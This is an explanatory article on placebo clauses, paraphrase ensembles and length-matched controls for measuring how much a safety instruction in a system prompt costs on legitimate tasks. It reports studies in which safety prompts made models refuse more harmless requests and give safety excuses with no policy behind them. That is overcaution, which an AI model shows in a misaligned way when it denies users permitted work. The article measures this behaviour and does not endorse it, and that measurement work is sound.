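# Placebo clauses and paraphrase ensembles as controls when measuring what a safety instruction costs

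## What does comparing a prompt with and without a safety clause measure?

Placebo clauses and paraphrase ensembles are experimental controls for measuring how much a safety instruction lowers a language model's performance on legitimate work. The instruction is usually in the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's message in every call to the model. A system prompt typically sets out the model's role, tools, rules and answer format. Many also contain a safety clause, a sentence or short passage that tells the model to avoid, refuse or check something for safety reasons. A typical clause might read, "Before you act, check whether the request could harm someone, and refuse if it could."

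Developers usually use a benchmark to measure how a safety clause affects a model's performance on ordinary tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each answer, and it yields a score such as the percentage of tasks the model solves. The experimenter runs the tasks with the existing system prompt, runs them again with the safety clause added, and subtracts the second score from the first. Each condition is an arm of the experiment. The task cost is the fall in score on legitimate tasks, in percentage points. If N is the score without the clause and S is the score with it, the simple contrast is N − S, which is positive when the score is lower with the clause.

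The answer depends largely on what the benchmark counts. *SkillShield* (2026), a paper on security prompts for coding agents, describes a test in which experimenters gave six models 731 legitimate programming tasks and counted only refusals on safety grounds. Five rival defences produced no such refusals, and 32 of SkillShield's 36 configurations had refusal rates of 0.68% or less. But the test did not measure whether the models could then finish the tasks, so a prompt that made an agent somewhat worse at programming without making it refuse would show no effect.

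### What changes when the clause goes in

If the two prompts differed only in their safety content, the subtraction would be enough, but the example clause above changes several things at once. The experimenter cares about the change in meaning, which gives the model a reason to stop and check, and sometimes to refuse. The clause also adds fifteen words, which the model processes as extra tokens (the word fragments that make up its input), and at least one more instruction to follow. It introduces words like "harm" and "refuse" into a text that may previously have been about spreadsheets, and it makes the tone more guarded. If the clause goes between a formatting rule and the user's question, it also moves the rule a sentence further from the question.

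Incidental text effects are changes in score that come from a clause's added length, wording, format or position, and not from what it asks for. They can be hard to distinguish from effects of the clause's meaning. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that use tools, which the researchers repeated in full after adding the phrase "always prioritize user privacy and data security" to the system prompt. Refusals that cited a safety reason with no policy behind it became more common in all four models, although the phrase prohibits nothing in particular. Comparing the two prompts can't show whether the models inferred a prohibition from the phrase, which would be an effect of meaning, or whether its vocabulary alone made them more likely to give privacy as an excuse.

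The two arms are also separate runs, and separate runs differ even when their prompts are identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents repeatedly on the same software-repair tasks. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of each token. Two runs tend to diverge within the first few percent of tokens, and the small differences then grow into different approaches to the task.

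*WatchPoint* (2026), a paper on web development agents, in effect includes an accidental test of the same thing. Two of its arms used the same coding model at temperature 0 and differed only in what happened after a first attempt failed, so their first-attempt scores should have matched. But 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one arm and failed in the other, and on one project the pass rate was 30% in one arm and 0% in the other. Differences in opposite directions mostly cancel out when averaged over 980 tasks, but they may not over a few dozen, and several published estimates of how much safety prompts lower performance rely on benchmarks of about that size.

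### Three published costs

In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer plan safely over long tasks. A safety-aware system prompt helped some of the models, and the researchers also tested whether it impaired harmless work. They took 20 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that call tools on one or more servers, and ran four open-weight models with the usual agent prompt and then with the safety-aware prompt added to every call. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.469 to 0.441, Llama-3.1-70B from 0.585 to 0.570 and Qwen3-32B from 0.652 to 0.642, while Qwen3-8B rose from 0.547 to 0.563. On 56 harmless cases adapted from their own benchmark, the changes ranged from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 3.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt does not degrade performance consistently across models. That is a fair conclusion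 from the mix of rises and falls, but how much performance any single model loses remains quite uncertain.

Chance could account for much of this. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and report no repeated runs, confidence intervals or significance tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which a single task gave one configuration an advantage of 0.300. A difference that large on one of 20 tasks would move the average by 0.015, about as much as the typical change on MCP-Bench. On the set of 56, each case counts for 1.8 points, so the fall of 8.9 points is a net change of five cases. If verdicts flipped between identical runs at the rate in *WatchPoint*, six or seven of the 56 would change, and the difference between two identical arms would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The fall is about twice that, and it is the largest of four.

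Even if the fall in completion rate is real, safety content may not explain it. Chen and colleagues print their prompts in full, and the ordinary and safety-aware versions differ in many other ways. The ordinary prompt describes "a helpful computer-use agent" and tells it to make a concrete plan and carry it out. The safety-aware prompt also calls the agent "security-conscious" and tells it to plan first and then act, and to watch for a list of attacks. When results keep repeating, the ordinary prompt tells the agent to stop and explain what remains unresolved, whereas the safety-aware prompt tells it to terminate the task. This difference in stopping rules could change the completion rate even without the list of attacks.

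Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. They gave three models 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects at three context lengths, with and without an extra system prompt. The extra prompt tells the model to consider before answering whether the pieces of information in its context could cause harm when combined. Complete refusals rose from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b, and fell from 3.3% to 1.7% for GPT-4.1. If the score is the share of requests that the model did not completely refuse, GPT-5.2 scores 11.0 points lower with the extra prompt.

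GPT-5.2's refusals rose from 7 to 40 out of 300 answers with the added instruction, and chance seems unlikely to explain so large a jump, even though the same 100 requests recur at each length. GPT-4.1's apparent improvement amounts to five answers and could easily be noise. The design does not show which part of the added prompt raised GPT-5.2's refusals, because the other arm had no added system prompt at all. The arms therefore differ in the presence of an extra instruction, the request to weigh something up before answering, the word "harm" and the actual concern with harm. An instruction to consider whether the combined information is accurate would share the first two. It seems unlikely to have raised refusals by 11 points, but Fu and colleagues did not test it, and they tried only one wording of the safety instruction.

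A model may over-refuse more because it has become readier to refuse in general or because it has become worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates these two effects and finds that system prompts have a larger effect on readiness to refuse. So GPT-5.2 may have become readier to refuse without becoming worse at recognising harmless requests.

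The third case, *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), uses a much longer system prompt, which draws on crisis counselling and tells the model to refuse dangerous requests in a supportive way. The paper compares this prompt on Qwen3.5-27B with no system prompt and with the single sentence "You are a helpful assistant". The benchmarks include MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects; HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description; and XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that look unsafe.

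| System prompt | MMLU, % correct | HellaSwag, % correct | XSTest, % of harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.43 | 63.77 | 13.2 |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 84.53 | 62.08 | 12.4 |
| PsychoSafe prompt | 85.05 | 57.11 | 24.0 |

Compared with no prompt, the PsychoSafe prompt lowers the HellaSwag score by 6.66 points and raises the MMLU score by 0.62. Barmina and colleagues report margins of error of about half a point for HellaSwag, as expected with around 10,000 questions, so the HellaSwag drop is too large to be explained by sampling error.

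Barmina and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of such refusals. With no system prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 80.20% on MMLU and 64.05% on HellaSwag. These scores reflect a change to the model's weights, so they don't measure the effect of a clause in a prompt. They are worth keeping separate from the prompt results because fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score and left HellaSwag nearly unchanged, whereas the prompt did the opposite.

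The counselling prompt lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests models on everyday descriptions. Refusals are unlikely to explain the drop, because HellaSwag contains very little that a model would refuse. The prompt imposes a fixed four-part structure on answers to sensitive messages, and for each of five kinds of risk it supplies an intervention strategy, helplines and two worked examples. Any of this could interfere with an unrelated task, and so could the prompt's length. Barmina and colleagues cite evidence that long inputs lower a model's performance as a reason for trying fine-tuning. The rise in refusals on XSTest is easier to connect with what the prompt asks for, but the design can't show how much of either change came from the prompt's content and how much from its length.

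### Splitting the simple contrast

Drug trials face a similar problem, since taking any pill can make a patient feel different. Researchers give some patients an inert pill and compare the drug with that. The counterpart here is a placebo clause, text that takes the place of the safety clause and matches it in stated respects, such as length, but carries no safety content. If P is the score with the placebo clause, then

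N − S = (N − P) + (P − S).

This identity holds for any value of P, so its usefulness depends on what the placebo shares with the safety clause. N − P is the part of the performance drop that appears when the added text is unrelated to safety. P − S is the part that remains when both prompts contain comparable added text.

The PsychoSafe table happens to include a crude third arm of this sort, because "You are a helpful assistant" has no safety content. Taking that arm as P, the 6.66-point drop on HellaSwag splits into 1.69 and 4.97, so about a quarter of the loss already appears with a five-word sentence that contains almost no instruction. On XSTest, the total rise in refusals is 10.8 points, of which the generic sentence accounts for −0.8 (two fewer refusals out of 250) and P − S for 11.6. Either term can be negative, so P − S can be larger than the total difference between the prompts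 with and without the safety clause.

The sentence is a poor placebo because it is far shorter than the PsychoSafe prompt. The 4.97 points on HellaSwag therefore still include any effects of the extra length, the worked examples and the answer format. A placebo as long as the PsychoSafe prompt might account for most of the 6.66 points, or for hardly more than the short sentence does.

A length-matched placebo clause gives a value of P that already includes the effect of adding that much text. Using a paraphrase ensemble, a set of differently worded clauses with the same meaning, and randomising the clause's position across trials keep the result from depending on one wording or placement. Accounting for chance variation also requires repeated runs. The final measurement is the residual difference, P − S averaged over wordings and positions. Attributing this difference to the safety content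 requires some assumptions about how the placebo and the clause each act on the model.

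## How is a length-matched placebo clause built?

The main difficulty in building a placebo clause is removing the safety content while keeping the clause's form. The placebos in *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether small code models can learn to repair their own errors, do something similar. They keep the parts of the prompt that the experimenters declared in advance, and either drop the relevant content or reassign it, so that one task comes with another task's error message. Reassignment doesn't work for a safety clause because every task gets the same clause, so the experimenter has to write new text.

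### From inert pills to irrelevant prompts

A placebo clause can keep the grammar of an instruction or a reason without its substance. A placebo pill has to look and taste like the drug, so that patients can't tell which one they are taking. Prompting has no real equivalent, because a model has to process the words of whichever clause it gets.

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested a placebo reason on 120 adults at a university copying machine. An experimenter asked to use the machine first and gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a "placebic" one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 93% with the placebic one and 94% with the real one. When it was large, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%.

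Nearly all of the small-favour effect seems to come from the form of a reason, rather than its content. Without the placebic requests, the result would have looked like evidence that people respond to good reasons. The large favour shows the opposite pattern, so a placebo result on one kind of task may not carry over to another. The groups were also very small. For the small favour, 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with the empty one. For the large favour, the real reason's advantage fell short of conventional significance. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, reports four further studies on whether people comply without thinking. The placebic control is useful whether or not they do.

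*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) applies the same control to language models acting as judges. Two models made decisions with or without written explanations of another system's predictions. They were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with real explanations and 45.8% with placebo ones. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

Webson and Pavlick (2021) made an early use of irrelevant text as a control for instructions to a language model in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Between the two sentences, they put a proper instruction ("Are we justified in saying that…"), an irrelevant remark, such as one about overboiling fish flakes for stock, or nothing. They then gave the models small numbers of training examples. The models learned about as fast with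 the irrelevant remarks as with the proper instructions, and generally did far worse with nothing in between. Comparing the instructions only with no text would have credited them with a gain that irrelevant text also produced.

This doesn't show that current models ignore what a prompt means. Today's system prompts most resemble Webson and Pavlick's tests with no examples, in which the two largest instruction-tuned models scored higher with proper instructions than with irrelevant remarks. Punctuation also matters when building a placebo. Webson and Pavlick had given the irrelevant prompts the same quotation marks and question marks as the real instructions, although the marks made no sense there. When they removed the marks, two of the three models they tested this way did substantially worse with the irrelevant text, so a placebo matched only on word count would have given a different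 result.

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a length-matched control for any study that attributes a change in a model's internal representations to the examples in its prompt. The paper uses random text, which is a weak stand-in for a safety clause because it matches little besides length.

### Matching length and form

The first step is to match the placebo clause to the safety instruction in length, counted in tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test, because models divide text differently. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, gave the same prompts to models from three companies. The prompts averaged 1,192 tokens for OpenAI's models, 1,335 for Google's and 1,354 for Anthropic's.

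Two texts with the same number of words can differ in tokens, since tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones. Matching by words is convenient, though, when an experiment covers many models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, replaced those replies with neutral text containing exactly as many space-separated words, and used the same count for every model.

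How much mismatch to tolerate depends on the length of the clause. Ten tokens are only 1% of a 1,000-token document, but a 40-word clause is perhaps 45 tokens long, so a single token is already about 2% of it and an exact match is the sensible target. *RoutePrism* (2026), which examines whether the order in which an agent builds its memory affects its answers, shows that exact matching is practical. It padded the two prompts in each pair to the same token count, and a further check added two different forms of padding. The effect under study remained each time. Another check also made the question start at the same token position in both prompts. A placebo clause does this automatically if it has the same number of tokens as the clause it replaces and goes in the same place.

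Two sets of prompts can have nearly the same average length even when the prompts within each pair differ. In *PsyAgent* (2026), which tests prompts that give a model a personality, the original prompts averaged 514.27 tokens and the controls 513.92, but the two prompts in a pair differed by 2.73 tokens on average. If an exact match would require stilted wording, one reasonable option is to record the leftover difference and include it in the analysis, as *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) does in a regression on how models handle familiar words that a prompt has redefined. Another is to make the control slightly too long, as in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), so that extra length can't explain an advantage for the prompts under test. If length lowers scores, comparing against a placebo that is one token too long will slightly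 understate how much the safety clause lowers them. Blank space is a bad way to make up the difference, because in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), long whitespace padding lowered one small model's score far more than readable filler did.

The placebo should also match the safety clause in form, with the same number of sentences, similar sentence lengths, and the same punctuation, line breaks, bullets and capitals. It should match the clause's grammatical mood where it can, so that a command replaces a command. It should also match the register, so a placebo for a stern clause in legal language shouldn't sound like a friendly tip.

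The experimenter then removes anything that bears on the task, which is hard because relevance depends on the task. A sentence about a library is irrelevant to questions on medieval history but not to programming tasks, where "library" is a technical term. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* chooses neutral words item by item. These are usually words like "thing" or "object", but where those would make sense in context, the researchers used others, such as "record" or "slot". *PsyAgent* has a different risk. Its control substitutes mismatched content from elsewhere in the dataset, which the paper acknowledges may introduce contradictory cues. A lower score with such a control may reflect the contradiction as well as the missing content.

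All of this should happen before any scored run. Webson and Pavlick wrote their main prompts before evaluating them, which kept them from choosing prompts based on the results.

### One safety clause and three placebos

The table shows a 40-word safety clause and three possible placebos for it. Each text has three sentences, of 18, 8 and 14 words.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Safety clause | Before you take any action, check whether the request could cause harm or help someone do something illegal. If it could, refuse and briefly explain why. Do not start any part of the task until you have completed this check. |
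| Neutral filler | Before the museum opens each day, a porter winds the old clock that stands beside the main staircase. If it rains, he also closes the skylight. He does not open the sculpture hall until he has finished his morning round. |
| Neutral instruction | Before you take any action, check whether the request mentions a harpsichord or names someone who plays one. If it does, quote that part and continue. Do not start any part of the task until you have completed this check. |
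| Topic-matched placebo | Before the final exam, law students check whether they can define harm and say what makes something illegal. If tutors refuse an extension, they explain why. They do not mark any part of the exam until every student has finished. |

Two instructions with equal word counts can still differ in token count. "Harpsichord" probably takes several tokens, and if that makes the neutral instruction too long when counted with the tested model's tokenizer, replacing the word with "piano" may fix it.

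The neutral filler has the same length and sentence structure as the clause, including the opening "Before" and the "not … until" at the end. This rules out the explanation that any 40 words in that place would have lowered the score, whether by lengthening the prompt or by pushing a formatting rule further from the user's question. The filler can't match the clause's imperative mood, because it must ask nothing of the model. Text about a museum porter is also unusual in a system prompt, and filler can have effects of its own.

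The neutral instruction keeps the command form and more than half of the original wording. It controls for the possibility that any order to check something before starting would lower the score. The two checks are comparable because both should come back negative on legitimate tasks. None of the requests is harmful, and a text search can confirm that none mentions a harpsichord, so the correct answer to every task stays the same. The model may still do worse with the neutral instruction than with the filler, since adding an instruction can lower scores even when it requires no change to the answer. If it does as badly as with the safety clause, the drop probably comes from being told to run a check first, and checking for harm lowers the score no more than checking for harpsichords.

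It's easy to write an instruction that sounds neutral but isn't. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied a reminder that discourages models from seeing connections that the evidence doesn't support. The control was a placeholder of roughly the same length, which in one task told the model to read the scenario carefully, follow the rating scale and justify its rating. The placeholder changed the models' internal activations less, or less consistently, than the real reminder did. This is reasonable evidence that length and generic instruction don't fully explain the reminder's effect. But careful reading and justification could improve the answers to many tasks. If a study measures how much a safety clause lowers task scores, a placebo like this might raise P, the score with the placebo, and make the drop look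 larger than it is.

The topic-matched placebo keeps the words "check", "harm", "illegal", "refuse" and "explain why", but drops the prohibition. This controls for the possibility that safety vocabulary alone makes a model more guarded. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* left this possibility open in its report on a phrase about privacy and data security. The fairest comparison is with the neutral filler, since both are descriptions with the same sentence lengths and differ mainly in subject.

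*AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of short stories for studying how models represent emotion, offers a stricter way to write such a text. Each emotional story has a neutral twin with the same characters, setting, objects and sentence structure, and a similar length. The twin changes only what makes the situation emotional, such as a threat, a loss or a betrayal. By that standard, the law-student example is a loose match because it replaces the whole scene. A closer twin would tell the model to check whether the request contains the word "harm" or "illegal", quote that part and continue. That would match both the vocabulary and the command form. But the model seems quite likely to take it as a hint to be careful with such requests, which would make it a poor placebo.

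The last step is therefore to check for leftover safety meaning. Raters who don't know the experiment's purpose read the texts one at a time, mixed in with real safety clauses, and answer two questions about each. Does the text mention harm, danger or the law? Does it tell an assistant to avoid, refuse or check anything for safety reasons? Both answers should be no for the filler and the neutral instruction. For the topic-matched placebo, the first answer should be yes and the second no. The experimenter decides in advance how many wrong answers disqualify a text.

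A separate language model can answer the same questions cheaply for dozens of drafts, and may identify associations that people miss. It should not be the model under test, and its answers should be checked against some human ones. Neither human raters nor a separate model can guarantee that a placebo is free of safety meaning for the tested model, because that model may respond to the text differently from how they read it.

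### An office-supply procedure as a control

Huang's experiment is a good model of careful matching, though it isn't about safety. It tests "skills", reusable files of instructions that a developer adds to an agent's prompt for a whole family of tasks. An AI coding agent wrote one skill for each of four kinds of data-science work: preparing data, extracting it from databases, statistical analysis and reporting. Each file contained a note on when to use it, a procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Huang ran each of nine model configurations three times on each of 56 tasks, and counted a task as passed if at least two runs passed.

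Huang first ran a component ablation, deleting the skill's examples, its reference notes or both to see which parts mattered. Pass rates ranged only from 67.3% to 68.5% across the four versions of the skill and a prompt with no skill, and no version differed reliably from that prompt.

This could mean that the advice was useless, or that it helped but the extra length hurt by about as much, since a full skill raised the average prompt from 287 to 1,293 tokens. To distinguish between these explanations, Huang replaced each skill with a coherent procedure for setting up a shared office-supply station. The replacement had the same wrapper and a similar layout, with its own steps, examples and notes. It falls between neutral filler and a neutral instruction because it gives instructions, but for a task the model is never asked to do.

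The control files matched the originals in length to within 1% under two OpenAI tokenizers. All four were four to eight tokens shorter under one tokenizer, and three were slightly longer under the other. But six of the nine configurations were Google or Anthropic models, for which Huang reports no separate check of the match.

| Prompt | All tasks, % passed | Data preparation, % passed |
|---|---|---|
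| No skill | 68.3 | 57.1 |
| Office-supply control | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| Full data-science skill | 67.5 | 50.8 |

With the full skill in place of the safety clause, the overall drop of 0.8 points splits into N − P = 1.4 and P − S = −0.6. Scores were therefore 0.6 points higher with the data-science advice than with the advice about office supplies, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.4. The control narrowed the conclusion from "adding these skills doesn't help" to "their content does no detectable good, even compared with irrelevant text of the same length". The 1.4-point loss with the office-supply text could easily be chance, so the control gave little support to the idea that length was masking a benefit. Huang acknowledges that an effect of one to three points in either direction remains possible. Only 17 of the tasks were of middling difficulty, where a prompt has the most room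 to change the result.

On the data-preparation tasks, the full skill lowered the pass rate by 6.3 points, and the office-supply text, which has no rules about missing data, lowered it by 4.7. Huang suggests that the skills did harm there because their general rules conflicted with particular tasks. In one case, the task said to fill in missing ages with the median, the reference notes recommended a different method, and the model followed the notes. That explanation is convincing for the individual case, but without the control it would be natural to blame the whole loss on bad advice. The counts are small, with eight passes out of 126 lost with the skill and six with the control, and the losses may not involve the same tasks.

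Huang calls the office-supply text "a control, not a harmless placebo" because unrelated instructions can still change what a model does. The experiment used only one irrelevant subject, so it can't show whether another, such as a procedure for watering plants, would have given the same result.

The same design can produce different results for different models. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) also compares skills, in this case for web development, with irrelevant text of equal length. Claude Sonnet lost 4.2 points with the real skills and 3.3 with the irrelevant text. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek lost almost nothing with the irrelevant text, so their loss came from the content of the skills. A developer who saw only the total loss, whether from a skill or a safety clause, wouldn't know whether to shorten the prompt or rewrite it.

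## Is any filler text neutral?

Splitting N − S into N − P and P − S works only if the placebo affects the score solely through the features it shares with the safety clause. Suppose a safety clause lowers a score by 3 points purely because of its length. A filler of the same length should also lower it by 3, but this one also makes the model answer more carefully, which adds 2 points. N − P is then 1 and P − S is 2, so the experimenter attributes a 2-point loss to the safety content when length caused all of it. A filler that confuses the model leads to the opposite mistake, because it lowers P and hides a real effect of the safety content.

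### Blank space and hidden tokens

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* compares kinds of filler on the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answering MMLU questions at a length of 4,096 tokens. The visible filler is neutral text, which in the paper's other tests means random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Another condition masks the filler so the model can't see it, and a third uses blank space.

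The last column of the table is a made-up example in which a safety policy of the same length lowers the score to 57.5%, exactly as the visible neutral text does, so its safety content has no effect.

| Filler | MMLU, % correct | N − P | P − S for a safety text scoring 57.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | – | – |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Masked text | 53.9 | 5.2 | −3.6 |
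| Whitespace | 36.0 | 23.1 | −21.5 |

This policy would falsely appear to raise the score by 21.5 points if the placebo were whitespace, and by 3.6 points if it were masked text.

Masking filler adds length without exposing the model to the filler's words, but it may still impair performance. It hides the filler from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, but still counts the filler's positions. The text before the filler and the text after it are therefore thousands of positions apart with nothing visible between them. Such gaps rarely if ever occur in training, so the gap itself may lower performance. A second experiment in the paper supports this. The same model had to recall a four-digit code from a context of about 32,000 tokens, and it was right 96% to 99% of the time with the filler visible but only 48% to 54% with it masked. If length were the cause, accuracy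 should have been at least as low with the filler visible.

Whitespace matches a safety clause in token count but in little else. Thousands of consecutive blanks are also unusual in a prompt. They did no harm at 2,048 tokens but a lot at 4,096. The reason isn't clear, but a control that behaves this way can't substitute for a paragraph of English.

Visible neutral text had the smallest loss, 1.6 points, which may be due to chance. But it isn't harmless for every model. In the code-recall test, OLMo-2-1B fell to 91% accuracy with 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, while the other four models stayed at 97% or above at lengths up to about 4,000 tokens. Filler stops being neutral when it contradicts the task. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was between 25% and 52% when at least one added sentence gave a different code for the same item. Sentences in the same format about other items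 did little harm. A placebo clause that happens to mention a file name or date format from the benchmark could cause a milder form of this problem.

All of these fillers are far longer than a typical safety clause. If the 1.6-point loss built up evenly over 4,096 tokens, a 50-token clause would account for about 0.02 points. The whitespace result gives reason to doubt that losses build up evenly, but 50 extra tokens still seem unlikely to do much through length alone. If a filler that short changes the score, its content or wording is the likelier cause.

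### Irrelevant text found by search

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for irrelevant system prompts that raise benchmark scores. Their prompts were about 45 to 180 words long, much closer to the length of a safety clause. A language model wrote 24 candidates on topics such as rituals, archives and night watches, and a filter rejected any that used the vocabulary of the task. The researchers scored the candidates on sample questions, kept the best five, had the language model write 24 variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. They chose the winner on a second set of questions and tested it on a third.

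With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% with the best of seven general-purpose prompting methods and 68.0% with prompts that an automatic optimiser had tuned to each benchmark. The two smallest models scored slightly lower with these prompts than with the best general-purpose method.

The irrelevant content may not have produced the gain, because every prompt also told the model to answer the question directly and finish with a line in a fixed format. The comparison scores also look low. With step-by-step prompting, Qwen3.5-27B got only 33% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, which is surprisingly poor for a recent model of its size. Long answers may have been cut off or missed in the marking, in which case telling the model to answer directly would raise scores regardless of the text before that instruction. Batorski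 and colleagues also tried prompts made mostly of meaningless character strings, with a little plain English about how to answer, and these did about as well as the coherent prompts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the format rule can't be the whole explanation, since on one benchmark the smallest model scored close to chance with that rule alone and improved when the researchers added a role, a tone of voice and a sense of duty.

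For anyone writing a placebo, it matters more that the researchers selected these prompts for their effect, from about 96 candidates. If irrelevant prompts had no effect on average but varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 96 independent draws would raise the score by about 2.5 points. This search should do better than independent draws because each round built on the winners of the last. *Spurious Prompts* is therefore decent evidence that some clause-sized texts with no bearing on a task can change the score substantially, but weak evidence about the effect of a randomly drawn filler, which could be close to zero.

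The winning prompts also tended to work well only with the model and benchmark they were selected on. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a prompt selected for it. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8% on the same problems with that prompt, compared with 53.2% with a prompt selected for it. Prompts from a medical multiple-choice benchmark did very badly on GSM8K, probably in part because they ask for a letter and the answers are numbers. A filler that is harmless with one model on one benchmark may therefore not be harmless elsewhere.

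The same arithmetic applies to an experimenter who tries several fillers and keeps one. If fillers differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of five will be about 1.2 points above their average, and the lowest about 1.2 below. An experimenter can therefore make the safety clause appear to lower scores more by keeping the highest-scoring filler, or less by keeping the lowest. This bias can arise without dishonesty if the experimenter discards a filler because its score "looks wrong".

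Checking that the text is off-topic won't catch this. Batorski and colleagues compared numerical representations of their prompts' meaning with those of the task descriptions. The winning prompts were about as dissimilar to the descriptions as random unrelated prompts, such as a request for a note about restoring a lighthouse lens.

### The filler's tone

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) varied the emotional tone of irrelevant text. They chose ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative texts from short everyday narratives that human readers had rated for pleasantness. One neutral text is about brushing out an elaborate hairdo after a party, and one negative text describes a foul-smelling drunk man. They placed each text before a short moral scenario, joined the two with the word "Later", and had the model choose between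 two actions.

The table gives the average probability of choosing the action that follows a common moral rule, in scenarios where one action is clearly better.

| Model | No added text, % | Positive, % | Neutral, % | Negative, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

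Llama-3.2-3B's score fell about 20 points with stories that human readers had rated neutral, and another 9 with negative ones. Qwen3-4B's score barely changed with the neutral stories but fell nearly 12 points with the negative ones. An experimenter who had tested the neutral stories only on Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4.1 would have had good reason to call them inert, despite their large effect on Llama-3.2-3B.

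These are moral choices, so the table can't show how much a story about a hairdo would lower a score in mathematics or programming. The stories are also long, averaging about 940 characters, and they come directly before the scenario, joined to it as one narrative by the word "Later". With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen3-4B's output sometimes linked the two, for example by suggesting that an untidy roommate in the story might have put the person in a bad mood. A filler about a museum porter at the top of a system prompt gives much less basis for such a link.

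In another of the paper's experiments, Shaw and colleagues put the stories in the system prompt and asked whether various everyday actions were wrong. GPT-4.1 gave "It's wrong" a probability of 29.0% with no story, 32.2% with a positive one, 32.8% with a negative one and 35.5% with a neutral one. The neutral stories changed its judgements most, which is evidence against the idea that a bland tone makes filler text safe to use as a control.

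Matching the placebo's tone to a stern safety clause helps, but a grim filler may have its own effects, as it did with Qwen3-4B. Telling the model to disregard the filler isn't a reliable fix either. When Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore morally irrelevant context, the effect of the stories grew in two model families.

Asking the tested model whether the filler matters is not enough either. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate users described in the prompt as having no preference on some matter, such as colour. Changing an unrelated trait, such as the user's appetite for risk, still shifted the models' choices on that matter in 37.7% to 76.3% of test cases, depending on the model, even though the models could correctly report that the user had no preference.

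Padding and neutral instructions can both change how often a model refuses, and the direction differs between models. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) showed this for padding in *When Refusals Fail*, though at lengths of 1,000 to 200,000 tokens. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that neutral instructions can also shift refusals. A study of over-refusal should therefore measure N − P for refusals in each model, even if the same filler did not reduce accuracy.

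### Drawing placebos from a population

Nobody can certify a single text as inert, so the alternative is to use many. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, proposed this for political science, where researchers often have one group read a persuasive text and another read an irrelevant one. They reviewed published experiments and found that researchers used placebos inconsistently. They argue that a placebo should account for nonspecific effects, which are the effects of incidental features of the experiment, such as having to read a passage before answering. A researcher who knew exactly what these effects were could write a placebo to reproduce them. Researchers usually don't know, so Porter and Velez recommend averaging over a large collection of placebos and leaving as little as possible to the researcher's choice.

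The researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate 5,000 short texts, and ran two experiments with 2,975 people. In one, the persuasive text argued against forgiving student loans. The other was about whether a university should allow a Ku Klux Klan rally, and used a text emphasising either free speech or public safety. Each person in the placebo group received one of the generated texts at random. Another group got no text, only the words "Please continue."

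In their supplement, Porter and Velez compare the two baselines. In the rally experiment, the free-speech version shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations measured against no text and by 0.19 against the placebos. The public-safety version shifted it by 0.13 and 0.10. The drop of 0.03 could easily be chance, but it was enough that the public-safety effect no longer met the usual threshold for statistical significance. The student-loan effect was 0.12 against either baseline. Readers also found the placebos somewhat less plausible as news stories than the real texts, so the placebos didn't perfectly match the incidental features they were supposed to reproduce.

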